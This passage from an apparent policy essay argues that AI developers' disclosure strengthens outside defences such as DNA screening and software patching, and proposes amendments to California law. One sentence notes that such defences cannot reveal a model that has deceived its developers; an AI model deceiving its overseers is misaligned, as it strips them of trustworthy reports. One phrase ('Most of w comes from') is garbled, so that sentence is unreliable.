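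The last possibility shows how these defences rely on disclosure. A screening company can't test for a disguise it has never heard of, and a developer that tests its models for biological risks may be the first to see one. If the developer tells the screeners privately, they can update their software before an open-weight model can produce the same disguise. Likewise, software suppliers can fix a flaw more quickly if somebody tells them where it is. Most of w comes from defenders who act on warnings like these. Without people to write and install fixes, early disclosure of a hacking capability would do little to protect hospitals, so spending on defence also makes disclosure more valuable.

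Defences such as DNA screening and hospital firewalls are much less useful against dangers that arise inside an AI company. They can't reveal that a model has deceived its developers, or stop the company's leaders from using an obedient system against their own government. For those threats there is no good substitute for information from inside the company, which the laws require only covered developers to provide.

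Where defences work, legislators could amend existing laws to support them. California could require large developers to warn affected software suppliers and DNA companies directly when a test reveals a relevant new capability, and let its emergency office pass on incident reports to other laboratories. These changes would help people prepare for what Elm's and Moonshot's models may soon be able to do, though the law still wouldn't cover either company.
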